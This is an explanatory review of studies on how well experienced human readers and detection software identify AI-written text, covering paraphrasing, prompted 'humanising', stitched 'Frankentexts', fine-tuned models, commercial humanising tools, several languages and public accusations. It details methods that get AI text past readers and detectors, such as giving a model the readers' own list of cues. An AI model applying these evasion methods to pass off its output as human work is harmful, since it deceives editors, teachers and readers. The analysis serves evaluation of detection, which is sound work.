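The strongest general models are now accurate and can explain their verdicts. Desai and colleagues had each model list its observations, quote the relevant passages and rate the strength of the evidence before giving a verdict. The models' explanations mostly cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, but agreed less on which piece was decisive.

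Both readers and models can give fluent explanations for wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 was 80.3% accurate when a model had written the prose from a person's ideas, but 35.4% accurate when it used a date to argue that the text must be older than LLMs.

Reasons are therefore most useful when someone else can test them. If a reader or a program finds that the expert quoted in the third paragraph does not exist, that is strong evidence, and the author can answer it by showing that the expert is real. But the author has no way to rebut a complaint that the prose feels too smooth, even if five people agree on it.

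A panel can still offer a second opinion that doesn't come from software. Two AI models that cite the same evidence may also make the same mistakes, so a second model is a weaker check than its accuracy suggests. Experienced readers probably make somewhat different mistakes. The case for using them would be stronger if researchers had tested a panel and current software on the same late-2026 texts and compared their mistakes.

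## Text altered to seem human

People can alter AI text before passing it off as their own. Russell and colleagues tested paraphrasing and humanising, each in a batch of 60 articles. The majority vote of their five experienced readers was correct for every article in both batches. Individually, the readers did well on the paraphrased batch, but two of them had serious trouble with the humanised one. The table gives true positive rates, with false positive rates in brackets.

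| | Paraphrased GPT-4o | Humanised o1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Annotator 1 | 100% (0%) | 90.0% (23.3%) |
| Annotator 2 | 86.7% (10.0%) | 86.7% (10.0%) |
| Annotator 3 | 93.3% (0%) | 0% (3.3%) |
| Annotator 4 | 100% (10.0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Annotator 5 | 93.3% (0%) | 93.3% (0%) |
| Pangram, standard version | 100% (0%) | 90.0% (6.7%) |
| Pangram, trained on humanised text | 100% (0%) | 96.7% (10.0%) |
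| GPTZero | 100% (0%) | 46.7% (3.3%) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 56.7% (3.3%) | 23.3% (3.3%) |
| Binoculars, higher-accuracy setting | 60.0% (6.7%) | 6.7% (0%) |

### Paraphrasing

For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o reworded its own articles one sentence at a time. Readers had recognized some of the earlier articles as AI-written because they quoted invented experts with names like Sarah Thompson, so the researchers also had the model use names from the original human-written articles.

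Neither change made the articles noticeably harder to recognise. On average, the readers identified 94.7% of them and mistook 4% of the human-written articles for AI, compared with 92.7% and 3.3% for GPT-4o's unedited articles. The readers' average confidence was 4.48 out of 5, higher than for any other batch.

Rewording may even have given readers more evidence of AI writing. They mentioned vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for correct verdicts on the reworded articles, compared with 69.8% for the unedited GPT-4o articles. Russell and colleagues call this counterintuitive and do not explain it. One likely reason is that GPT-4o also did the rewording, so the same model's tendencies shaped each sentence twice.

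The readers also mentioned quotations more often than in any other batch, in 33.8% of these explanations. They noticed that the quotations always had the same format, such as appearing only at the end of a paragraph. Rewording single sentences can't move a quotation or remove a tidy conclusion.

The same rewording lowered the detection rates of two of the software detectors far more. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had identified all of GPT-4o's unedited articles, but they identified only 17 and 18 of the 30 paraphrased ones, respectively. Both measure how predictable the wording is, which paraphrasing changes.

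Length may have helped the readers with this batch. The paraphrased articles averaged 123 words fewer than the human ones, the largest gap in the study. Someone who called the shorter articles AI-written and the longer ones human would have been right about two times in three. But length is not among the 14 kinds of cue the researchers found in the readers' explanations, and length alone could not have produced scores this high.

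### Humanising

Before the last batch of articles, the researchers paid each reader $45 to list the clues they looked for, and combined the lists into their guide to AI writing. They gave o1-Pro the guide and some earlier articles, and told it to write articles that even a reader with the guide would think a human wrote. This was a hard test in one respect, since few people who disguise AI text have a list of what their readers look for.

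Four of the readers still caught 92.5% of the humanised articles on average, compared with 95% of o1-Pro's unedited ones. Annotator 3 caught none of them, and labelled 59 of the 60 articles human and one, written by a journalist, AI-generated. This reader relied on informality as a sign of a human writer even more than with o1-Pro's unedited articles, mentioning formality in 83.3% of explanations, up from 66.7%.

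The majority came closer to making an error than its perfect score suggests. Annotator 3 was wrong about every AI article, so two more mistakes on any one of them would have made the majority wrong. The other four readers made nine mistakes on AI articles. Since the majority was always right, these must have been on nine different articles, each decided by three votes to two. If the nine mistakes had fallen at random, there would have been about a 63% chance that at least two landed on the same article and made the majority wrong.

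The readers at least sensed that the batch was harder, giving 15.1% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating (1 out of 5).

### The cues that survived

The instructions removed some of the evidence. Readers mentioned vocabulary in 42.3% of their explanations for correct verdicts, down from 57.1% for o1-Pro's unedited articles.

Humanising mostly fixed the choice of names, which were more varied and often belonged to real people connected with the subject. But the humanised articles still used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." for these people much more often than journalists do, which was another sign of AI writing.

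Some of the remaining signs took more judgement to spot. One reader objected to wheat that "stores" a lineage and genes that are "honed", wording that may result from a model avoiding its usual words. Another complained that an article was inspirational from start to finish and never addressed whether people had objected to women appearing on stage. A model can easily avoid listed words, but identifying the most interesting question missing from a story is harder, and o1-Pro had no reporting to draw on.

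The guide was also limited to what the readers could put into words. If they relied partly on impressions they couldn't describe, the model had no instructions for removing whatever caused those impressions.

GPT-4o, using the same guide, identified only one of the 30 humanised articles as AI-written. The articles avoided enough of the guide's clues for GPT-4o to miss the rest, but four experienced readers still identified nearly all the articles.

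### How suspicion leads to false accusations

Annotator 1 correctly identified 27 of the 30 humanised articles as AI-written but also mistook seven of the 30 human-written articles for AI. In the previous four batches combined, this reader had made that mistake with only three of 120 human-written articles. If these ten errors had been spread at random over the five batches, the chance of seven or more falling in the same batch would be about 1 in 400.

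When the obvious signs are missing, a reader who expects disguised text can either keep the old standard and miss more AI articles, or lower it and act on weaker signs, such as a slightly stiff quotation, that also appear in human articles. The readers had just written out their clues for the researchers, which may have put them on their guard.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, assumes that a reader feels some degree of suspicion about each article and makes an accusation whenever it passes a personal limit. As a rough estimate from the simplest version of the model, Annotator 1 would have caught about 57% of the humanised articles instead of 90% if they had kept to one false accusation in 30.

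If only 5% of the texts were AI-written and Annotator 1 made errors at the same rates as in this batch, five out of six of the texts they labelled as AI-written would be human-written.

Annotator 4 caught all 30 articles and Annotator 5 caught 28, both without a false accusation, so lowering the standard wasn't the only way to catch them. Their results also make it unlikely that the human articles in this batch simply looked more like AI writing. Pangram had a similar difficulty to Annotator 1's, on a smaller scale. The version trained on humanised text caught two more AI articles than the standard version but wrongly flagged three human ones instead of two.

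### What the humanised batch left untested

A panel of five readers recognised all 30 humanised articles, which one model had written under one set of instructions. This result is too narrow to support the conclusion by Russell and colleagues that their readers are "robust" to humanising. A panel that missed one such article in ten on average would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

Jenna Russell, the paper's first author, tried several ways of making AI articles seem human and found that rewriting finished articles often left signs of AI writing in place or even added new ones. The team chose the final method because it produced articles that could fool Russell herself. Nobody measured how well she could identify AI text, and the results suggest that at least three of the readers were better at it. The researchers also didn't revise the method after seeing which articles the readers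 had caught, though a determined cheat could do this with the help of a good reader.

Russell and colleagues mention commercial humanising services, but their readers judged none of the output from these services. The readers also saw no AI articles reworked by a skilled human editor or written by a model fine-tuned to write like a particular person. The researchers describe evasion as underexplored and expect that more advanced methods could challenge both people and software.

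Other researchers have since studied some of these harder cases. None gave the texts to readers with a proven record of detecting AI writing, and several did not ask anyone to judge whether a person or an AI had written the text.

### Stories assembled from human sentences

Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, had models build short stories, which they call Frankentexts, mostly from other people's sentences. A model received a story idea and 1,500 random paragraphs from published books, with instructions to copy about 90% of the story word for word from those paragraphs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories were about 500 words long and, on average, 75% copied. Pangram classified 59% of them as human-written.

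Researchers asked three freelance readers to judge 30 Frankentexts, including their authorship. On average, the readers thought 56% of the stories were probably AI-written. Pangram flagged 33% of the same stories as AI-written or mixed, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flagged none.

Pham and colleagues conclude that most of the readers were better than the software at identifying AI involvement. The evidence is thin because the 30 stories included no human-written ones for comparison. The ordinary readers in the 2025 pilot called about 52% of human articles AI-written, so a reader with no ability to detect AI writing could easily have suspected 56% of these stories. Pangram's 33% is stronger evidence, since the program seldom flags human writing.

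The three readers also agreed with each other about which stories looked suspicious slightly less than chance would predict, scoring −0.075 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An appendix to the paper splits the verdicts 61% to 39%, which doesn't match the 56% figure whichever share means "AI".

The readers' comments suggest that they noticed where sentences had been joined. They mentioned sudden changes of tone and awkward punctuation, and one asked, "Random bits and pieces from elsewhere perhaps?" An editor could fix many of these signs of careless assembly. Whether the text should count as AI-written is also debatable, since a model had chosen and arranged sentences that people had written.

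In a non-fiction version, closer to the articles in the 2025 study, Gemini built 100 news articles, copying 66% of their text from fragments of real journalism. Pangram flagged only 41% of the articles. No human readers tried to identify these articles, but Pham and colleagues noticed that they read more like stories than news and contained invented sources, including a "Dr. Thorne". A reader who looked up the people quoted would have had a good chance of catching the invented sources.

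### Models trained on one author's books

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so even its unedited output may lack the usual signs of AI writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this on literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. AI models did the same task, at first with only instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

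The same 28 writers, along with 516 general readers with college degrees, compared human and AI passages side by side. The writers never judged their own work. The researchers asked which passage was better written or which was closer to the original author's style, not which one a machine had written.

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports the trained writers' choices by majority vote. The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the model had only instructions and examples, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI passage in 62%.

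The software results changed even more sharply. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from the ordinary models and 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% and none, respectively. The fine-tuned figures come from only 30 passages, one per model, so Pangram's 3% is a single passage.

The general readers already rated the ordinary models' passages as better written than the human ones. These ratings don't show whether the readers could tell the two apart, because a reader can enjoy a passage while suspecting that a machine wrote it.

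The trained writers tended to like a passage from an ordinary model less when Pangram rated it as more likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. The link largely disappeared after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning thus seems to have removed some features that bother skilled readers, and experienced readers may well use the same features as cues. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether other cues remained.

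Many of the writers also doubted their own ability to tell the difference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them and told them that they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New Yorker* report in which accomplished novelists struggled to distinguish such imitations from human prose. The report comes closest to testing detection, but it is journalism about a few people. The interviews recorded how confident the writers felt after a surprising result, and confidence has been a poor guide to accuracy in other studies.

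The results also come from short passages of literary imitation. The human writers were imitating someone else's style, which may have made their prose less distinctive than usual. An 800-word article from a model fine-tuned on a columnist's work might be just as hard to identify as AI-written, or mistakes might reveal its origin, since an article needs facts and quotations that a page of fiction doesn't.

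### Writers who expected a detector

Most people who disguise AI text probably do so by hand. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether a warning leads people to do this successfully. Twenty-one people, all with access to a Claude chatbot, wrote opinion pieces of 200 to 400 words on remote work. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and nine did not.

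Another 251 people, recruited mostly through social media, compared a warned writer's piece with an unwarned writer's and were asked to choose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's text in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. Most pairs had no correct answer, because writers in both groups had copied most of their text from the chatbot. The judges did not know that both groups had access to it.

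Tabach calculates that chance would almost never produce such a result. But the calculation treats the 1,999 choices as independent, though they all concern the same 41 texts by 21 people. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and the judges picked that person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the figure falls to 52.1%. Even if every choice were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

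The writer who worked without AI is the most informative case for detection. Judges compared entirely human text by this writer with text that usually came largely from a chatbot. They chose correctly about three-quarters of the time, mostly after reading only a 150-word preview of each piece. One writer is too few for a general conclusion, and choosing between two texts is easier than judging one alone. Still, the result suggests that avoiding AI did more to make text seem human than worrying about a detector did.

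The experiment also does not show what careful editing can achieve. Writers had about 15 minutes for each piece and faced no penalty if the tool flagged their work, and few rewrote much. Pham and colleagues left light human editing out of their tests because it takes too much time or money to do in bulk, but that limit does not apply to a student with one essay to hand in.

### Commercial humanising tools

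Two audits from 2026 tested commercial tools that alter AI text to seem human, using only detection software to measure the results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* ran AI-written and AI-edited versions of 642 scientific abstracts through one such tool. Before the alteration, Pangram missed 13% to 20% of these versions, depending on the period the abstracts came from, and GPTZero missed 38% to 45%. Afterwards, both programs missed at least 96%.

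An author who had a model polish an abstract was therefore far more likely to be flagged than one who also ran the result through the tool. The audit did not check whether the altered abstracts kept their meaning. Their average length grew from 180 words to 229, and their vocabulary became less varied, although longer texts naturally repeat more words.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested whether 11 commercial tools preserved facts when rewriting text. In October 2026 each tool rewrote the same 33 AI-written texts, including essays, business emails and news articles. A program compared each rewrite with the original for changes to numbers, dates, names and anything in quotation marks. Twenty of the texts contained at least one such detail, and each tool changed or dropped details in 35% to 65% of those 20.

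Most of the changes were to wording in quotation marks. No tool kept more than four of the 15 quoted passages word for word. But only six of the passages were statements by named people. The rest included sample phrases and a term for a kind of leave, which a writer can often reword harmlessly. The tools altered numbers, dates or names in between 11% and 58% of the texts that contained any. Only AI systems checked the program's accuracy, and up to a sixth of the alterations it reported may be false alarms.

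A reader who checks facts could use some of this damage as a clue. Anyone can compare a quotation from a public speech or a company's revenue figure with the record. Wang and colleagues also tested a freely available humanising model on American government texts, where most of the quoted passages were statements by named people. The model kept at least 97% of the numbers and names but reworded 67% to 78% of the quotations, despite instructions to leave them alone.

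Other damage is noticeable only to someone who has the original text. One rewrite changed advice to rest for two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and both versions sound sensible. Another rewrite misspelled "Champlain" as "Champlian" in the name of a building, Champlain Towers South. An experienced reader who knows that models rarely misspell words might take the error as a sign of a human writer.

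Factual errors are also weak evidence of AI authorship, because people misquote and miscalculate too. But such errors give an editor a reason to ask the author for notes or sources, which is useful whether or not the author used AI.

The tools differed greatly in how well they evaded detection. Seven commercial detectors gave the most evasive tool's output an average 96% probability of being human, and the least evasive tool's 13%. The lowest score went to a product from the company whose tool had defeated Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts. Different texts, settings or updates could explain the contrast, but it shows that one audit's results are a poor predictor of another's.

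Success against one judge is also a poor guide to success against another. On the government texts, rewriting by the freely available model made AI text somewhat easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to tell from human writing. It made the text harder for Jev, a general-purpose AI model that chooses between stated options, although Jev still did better than either. Given one human original and one humanised text, Jev would rate the humanised one as more likely to be AI about 86% of the time. At its ordinary setting, however, it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

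### How robust are experienced readers?

Good evidence suggests that experienced readers can still identify AI-written text after it is paraphrased, at least when a model rewords its own text. All five readers caught at least 26 of the 30 articles, and their average scores hardly changed.

The evidence that experienced readers can identify humanised text is much weaker. The panel succeeded, but one member was useless on this material, another mistook nearly a quarter of the human-written articles for AI text, and nine of the 30 AI articles came within one vote of being missed. The humanising method may also have been mild by current standards. Pangram's standard version caught 90% of these articles, while a later version caught under 4% of the humanised abstracts. The abstracts were much shorter, which explains some of the difference, but the readers have not been tested on text known to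 evade the best software so often.

Experienced readers might still identify AI text that has been altered to seem human. Commercial tools exist mainly to get text past software, and the readers had no trouble with paraphrased articles that two detection programs missed nearly half the time. A tool that lowers a detector's score may leave empty quotations and an uplifting ending unchanged. Fine-tuned models and skilled editors seem more likely to fool readers, because they can change the features that good readers notice. Both predictions are guesses at present.

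An experiment could settle much of this at moderate cost. Researchers would collect 300 human articles and 240 AI articles by a current model, each about 800 words long. They would leave 60 of the AI articles unedited, run 60 through a commercial tool, and give 60 to a professional editor, who would spend an hour on each. The last 60 would come from models fine-tuned on particular journalists' work. Some of the human articles should be edited just as heavily, so that readers couldn't treat traces of revision as a sign of AI.

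Ten experienced readers, chosen for their record on other texts, would read all 540 articles in mixed batches and judge each one's authorship separately from its quality. Half of the readers, picked at random, would learn beforehand that some articles were disguised. Comparing the two groups would show how much suspicion increases false accusations. If a panel of five missed none of the 60 articles in a category, its miss rate for that kind of disguise would probably be below 5%. If it accused none of the 300 human authors, its false positive rate would probably be below 1%.

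At the 2025 study's average pay, the 5,400 verdicts would cost about $15,200, excluding editing and fine-tuning. Current detectors should judge the same articles. In a further round, readers could look up the names, figures and quotations to test whether the factual errors that humanising tools introduce make AI-written articles easier to identify.

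## Fiction, other languages, newer models and public accusations

The panel in the 300-article test read edited American journalism and imitations of it by three models from 2024. Other researchers have tested readers on stories, other languages and later models, but they mostly selected their readers differently or did not select them at all. A poor result in these studies may therefore be due to the kind of text, the readers, or both.

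### Fiction

Russell and colleagues ran a small pilot on stories from Reddit. They write that readers did better on the stories than on the articles, but their table appears to contradict this. It lists a true positive rate of 96.7% and a false positive rate of 93.3% for the pilot reader who later became Annotator 1. Someone with those rates would call nearly every story AI-written and be right about half the time, yet this reader judged 58 of 60 articles correctly. The 93.3% is therefore probably the share of human stories that the reader recognised as human, which would make the false positive rate 6.7% and the accuracy about 95%.

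If so, Annotator 1 was about as good at judging stories as articles. But this is one person's result, and the percentages fit a test with only 30 stories of each kind, so it is weak evidence of how well the other panel members would judge stories.

A much larger study found no such skill in the general public. For *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran two experiments in which they gave 905 adults two short stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and asked who had written which. Accuracy was about 40% in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

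Even if just 200 of the 905 people took part in that experiment, guessing would produce a figure as low as 40% only about once in 350 times. Many of these readers must have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, as some of the Czech participants did.

In another part of the study, Sears and Weisberg had 1,682 people each rate one of six stories, three written by humans and three by ChatGPT. The AI stories got higher ratings, but people also rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it. Readers may therefore guess wrong more often than right because they assume that the better story is the human one. If the guessing experiments used the same six stories, their results depend on only three pairs, and three other pairs might have led to 60% correct guesses.

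Sears and Weisberg found that people who rated themselves as more expert in AI guessed better, while expertise in fiction made no difference. This supports the idea that experience helps, unlike the Czech and Japanese experiments, in which frequent AI users had no clear advantage. But self-rated AI expertise is not the same as experience editing AI drafts for a living, and nobody screened these participants for skill.

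Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), a newspaper article about the study, begins with the claim that AI texts are now virtually indistinguishable from human ones. The study supports this only for a few short stories and for readers who had shown no particular ability to tell them apart.

An informal test of very short fiction had a similar result. In August 2025 the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence (2025) posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog and asked visitors to rate them and guess their origin. According to aicentral's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, Lawrence and three other established authors had written four of them and ChatGPT 5 the rest. In total, 964 people voted. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that as a group they judged three stories correctly and three wrongly, and were undecided about two.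 They also rated the AI stories higher on average. One of the authors took the test and got four out of five guesses wrong.

Lawrence warns that the test wasn't scientifically rigorous, and eight stories are too few to identify a good reader, since someone who guesses gets six or more right about 15% of the time. Pooling nearly a thousand votes didn't help, because most of the voters had no skill at spotting AI writing. The voters were presumably keen readers of fantasy, so the result also fits Sears and Weisberg's finding that knowing fiction doesn't help.

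AI poetry may be no easier to identify. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study in which readers judged 46.6% of poems correctly and preferred the rhythm and beauty of the AI ones.

The headline of 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* gives the opposite impression. The article is about *StoryScope*, in which software separated human stories from AI ones by narrative habits such as explaining the theme. Both findings can be true, because the *StoryScope* stories were much longer than Lawrence's, which had little room for a subplot in 350 words.

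There is still no test of whether people who have shown they can identify AI-written articles can do the same with stories of several thousand words. They might do well on ordinary model output, where clichés and tidy morals are common. Fiction from a model fine-tuned on one author's books would be harder to identify.

### Other languages

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, which covers nine languages, Wang, Xing and colleagues tried to find the upper limit of human ability to detect machine text. Their 19 judges were native speakers with a background in language technology: six final-year undergraduates with one or two years of research on detecting machine text, three people at master's level, six doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers. Together they judged 8,778 examples, with an average accuracy of 87.6%.

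These readers probably knew LLMs at least as well as the five in the 300-article test, although they were researchers, not editors. The table shows some of their results. In the pair tests, readers saw a human text and an AI text and had to pick the human one.

| Text | Task | Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian news, AI versions by GPT-4o | Pairs | 1 | 100% |
| English peer reviews | Pairs | 1 | 99.8% |
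| Chinese answers to online questions, AI versions by GPT-4o | Pairs | 5 | 99.6% |
| Italian news, AI versions by a small model fine-tuned for Italian | Pairs | 1 | 88.0% |
| Japanese news | Pairs | 2 | 86.4% |
| Hindi news | Pairs | 1 | 85.2% |
| Vietnamese news | Pairs | 1 | 80.3% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pairs | 2 | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pairs | 1 | 50.7% |
| Russian academic summaries | Single texts | 1 | 80.0% |
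| Arabic dialect tweets | Single texts | 1 | 50.1% |

Much of the high average comes from tests that paired a human text with an AI one. A teacher or editor usually has one text and no human version to compare it with. Only the Russian summaries and the Arabic tweets tested this situation, and both results were among the lowest. Across those 1,200 examples, readers were right less than 58% of the time. The lack of a comparison text isn't the only reason, because tweets are very short and these were in four dialects.

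Among the tweets in Levantine Arabic, the reader recognised 69.3% of the human tweets as human but only 14.7% of GPT-4o's as AI-written. GPT-4o's tweets therefore passed as human more often than people's tweets did.

The researchers attribute the failures on Wikipedia articles to models having been trained on so much of Wikipedia that they reproduce its style closely. That may be right, but volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia have found enough signs of AI writing to fill a long guide. Perhaps an experienced Vietnamese editor would have done better than the one undergraduate who judged those articles.

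Sixteen of the 21 tests depended on a single reader, so the differences between languages could come from the readers. Where several people judged the same Chinese texts, their scores were within three percentage points of each other. The readers in the 300-article test varied far more, catching between 16.7% and 100% of o1-Pro's articles. Either the 19 researchers were a more uniform group or the Chinese pairs were easy.

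The readers' cues resembled those in the English study. Human texts contained more exact numbers, names, dates and links, while the AI versions stayed general. In several languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the AI texts also lacked regional, cultural or religious nuance, though only a reader who knows the culture is likely to notice. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood, but seeing this requires comparing many texts, so it would be of little use for judging a single essay.

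Some of these signs are easy to weaken. When Wang, Xing and colleagues described the differences to the models and asked for new versions, readers judged that the gap had closed at least partly in over half of cases. Cultural nuance and variety proved harder to add. The Italian results suggest that fine-tuning can also help hide AI authorship, since the reader who caught every GPT-4o article had more trouble with articles from a far smaller model fine-tuned for Italian.

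Native speakers who know LLMs well can therefore recognise AI text in several languages, at least when they can compare it with a human version. This doesn't settle whether a panel of Hindi or Vietnamese editors could match the American result on single articles. The results so far give more reason for confidence about detection in Chinese and Italian than in Hindi or Vietnamese.

### Newer models

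The newest model in the 300-article test was o1-Pro. By December 2026, Desai and colleagues were testing detection software on text from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Some tests, such as Lawrence's, have given human readers text from some later models, but those readers had not first shown that they could recognise AI text. The best evidence for how a screened panel would handle newer models is still the five readers' performance in the original study on models that were new to them.

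The readers' majority vote missed only one of the 60 unedited articles by Claude and o1-Pro. They would probably have done much worse if they had merely memorised ChatGPT's habits.

Still, the relevant sample is two models, however many articles each wrote. A panel that fails on one in three new models would pass two such tests in a row 44% of the time.

o1-Pro wasn't very different from the models the readers already knew. It came from OpenAI, as did the ChatGPT models that all five used. Before reaching it, they had also judged 180 articles, half of them written by AI in response to the same kind of prompt. Someone who encounters a new model at work hasn't had that practice.

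The main reason for caution is Annotator 3's failure on o1-Pro's casual style. The panel's majority vote remained accurate because the other four readers did not share this weakness. If one more reader had been fooled as badly, the majority would have caught about nine in ten of the AI articles, and with two more, about four in ten. These estimates use the readers' results on o1-Pro's unedited articles and assume that their mistakes were independent. A future model could fool three readers at once by dropping a habit that all of them rely on to identify AI writing.

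Experiments with ordinary readers can't show whether newer models are harder to recognise. In *Can Humans Tell?*, participants failed to distinguish AI news from human news for any of the six models tested, but ordinary readers were also close to chance with GPT-3 and GPT-4o. People who are already guessing can't get much worse, so their scores would look the same even if newer models were harder to recognise.

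Desai and colleagues found that software could usually identify which leading company's model had written a text, even for 2026 models, so newer models' writing still has distinctive patterns. People may not notice these patterns, but experienced readers keep using LLMs and might learn a new model's patterns as it replaces the old one.

Repeating the study with five readers and a new batch of 60 articles would cost about $850 at the original study's average pay, plus the expense of screening the readers. If a different current model wrote each batch, a few batches would show how often a panel fails on an unfamiliar model.

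### Accusations in public

Outside experiments, people accuse authors of using AI because of how their prose reads. In May 2026, people accused a writer whose story was competing for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Granta*, the literary magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for investigating so naively. The writer was cleared of misconduct, and the story won the overall prize.

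Desai and colleagues, who recount the case, argue that *Granta* was a few months early in asking a chatbot, rather than naive, because the latest models identify AI prose about as well as specialised detectors. In their tests, though, GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, correctly judged who had written the prose only 75% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Whichever version *Granta* used, an unexplained yes or no from a chatbot in May 2026 was weak evidence for or against anyone.

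We can learn little from the case about how well readers detect AI. The outcome counts against the accusers, and there is no reason to treat the writer as guilty. But experimenters know the origin of every text because they produced or collected it, while investigators have to reconstruct it afterwards, usually from the author's word and any drafts. We also can't work out how often readers are right from one case, even if its facts are beyond dispute.

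Other authors have lost publishing deals or had books removed from sale after accusations of AI use, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). It links to a *Wall Street Journal* report on an author who says he is innocent after concerns about AI derailed his $2 million book deal.

Even an unproven accusation may do harm. Sears and Weisberg found that people thought less of a story when they believed ChatGPT had written it, whether or not it had.

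Some readers also accuse authors of using AI in ordinary book reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 Amazon reviews, with one to three stars, of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The accusation appeared in 38 reviews (4.4%). The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews), followed by gardening books, at 5.7%.

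The concentration in books about AI has at least two possible explanations, which can't be distinguished from the reviews. The subject may prompt disappointed customers to call a shallow book "AI-generated" when they just mean that it is bad. Or more of these books may really be AI-written, since this category had the highest proportion of self-published titles.

Some reviewers had better evidence than writing style. Several people independently complained that the same book was full of ChatGPT's responses or that its author didn't exist. Others pointed to AI-generated pictures. Anyone can check such claims without being a good judge of prose. These cases show that readers sometimes catch careless publishers, but Russell and colleagues tested a different skill.

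None of this yields an error rate, because the reviews would look the same whether all 38 accusations were right or all were wrong. Misses can't be counted either, because a reviewer who mistakes an AI-written book for a human one has nothing to report. Publicity also distorts the picture, since a famous prize or a large advance makes an accusation newsworthy, while most AI texts that go unnoticed at first are never discovered.

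Running the disputed books through a detector would show how often reviewers agree with the software, but a person might still have written a passage that both flag as AI-written.

A book published before ChatGPT's release can't contain its prose, so an accusation that AI wrote the book is almost certainly false. Nearly half of the study's books on computer security and programming languages, its two technical categories other than AI, appeared before 2023. Researchers could collect many more reviews that were written after ChatGPT's release but concern older books, and count the accusations. This would measure how often reviewers wrongly accuse human authors, but not how many AI-written books they miss.

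Ordinary readers are only moderately good at identifying AI-written reviews when their answers can be checked. In an online test by Lancaster University (2026), people judged sets of 15 positive hotel reviews and were right 64.8% of the time across 7,066 completed tests. The university sensibly concludes that "it sounds AI-generated" isn't proof. Hotel reviews are short, and an experienced reader would have far more evidence in a whole book, but the public can't tell which accusers are experienced readers.

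### Human writing that sounds like AI

False accusations may also become more common because people are picking up the models' vocabulary. The Reuters Institute reports a rise in words such as "delve", but some of it may come from AI text counted as human writing, or from human drafts that a model has polished. The research on podcasts and other speech is better evidence that people's own habits are changing, although a speaker can also read from an AI-written script.

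A fairly small rise in people's use of words associated with AI could greatly increase false accusations by a reader who goes by vocabulary. Suppose a reader calls an article AI-written whenever it contains at least four words from a list. If human articles contain one listed word on average, and the words occur independently of one another, about 1.9% of human articles will reach four by chance. A 50% increase in people's use of these words, to an average of 1.5, would more than triple that share, to 6.6%, and an average of two would raise it to 14.3%.

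The reader could respond by requiring five listed words, which would bring the false positive rate back to 1.9% when human articles average 1.5 listed words. But if AI articles contain eight listed words on average, the reader would then miss 10% of them instead of 4%. A reader who doesn't know that human usage has shifted also has no reason to change the rule.

Real readers don't count words like this, and they weigh other evidence. Still, the example suggests that the false positive rates from the 300-article test may be out of date, because nearly all of its human articles came from 2023 and 2024. Annotator 2, who relied on vocabulary, would probably be affected most by the change. Annotator 5, who asked whether quotations sounded like speech, should be affected less, unless the people quoted also start to talk like chatbots.
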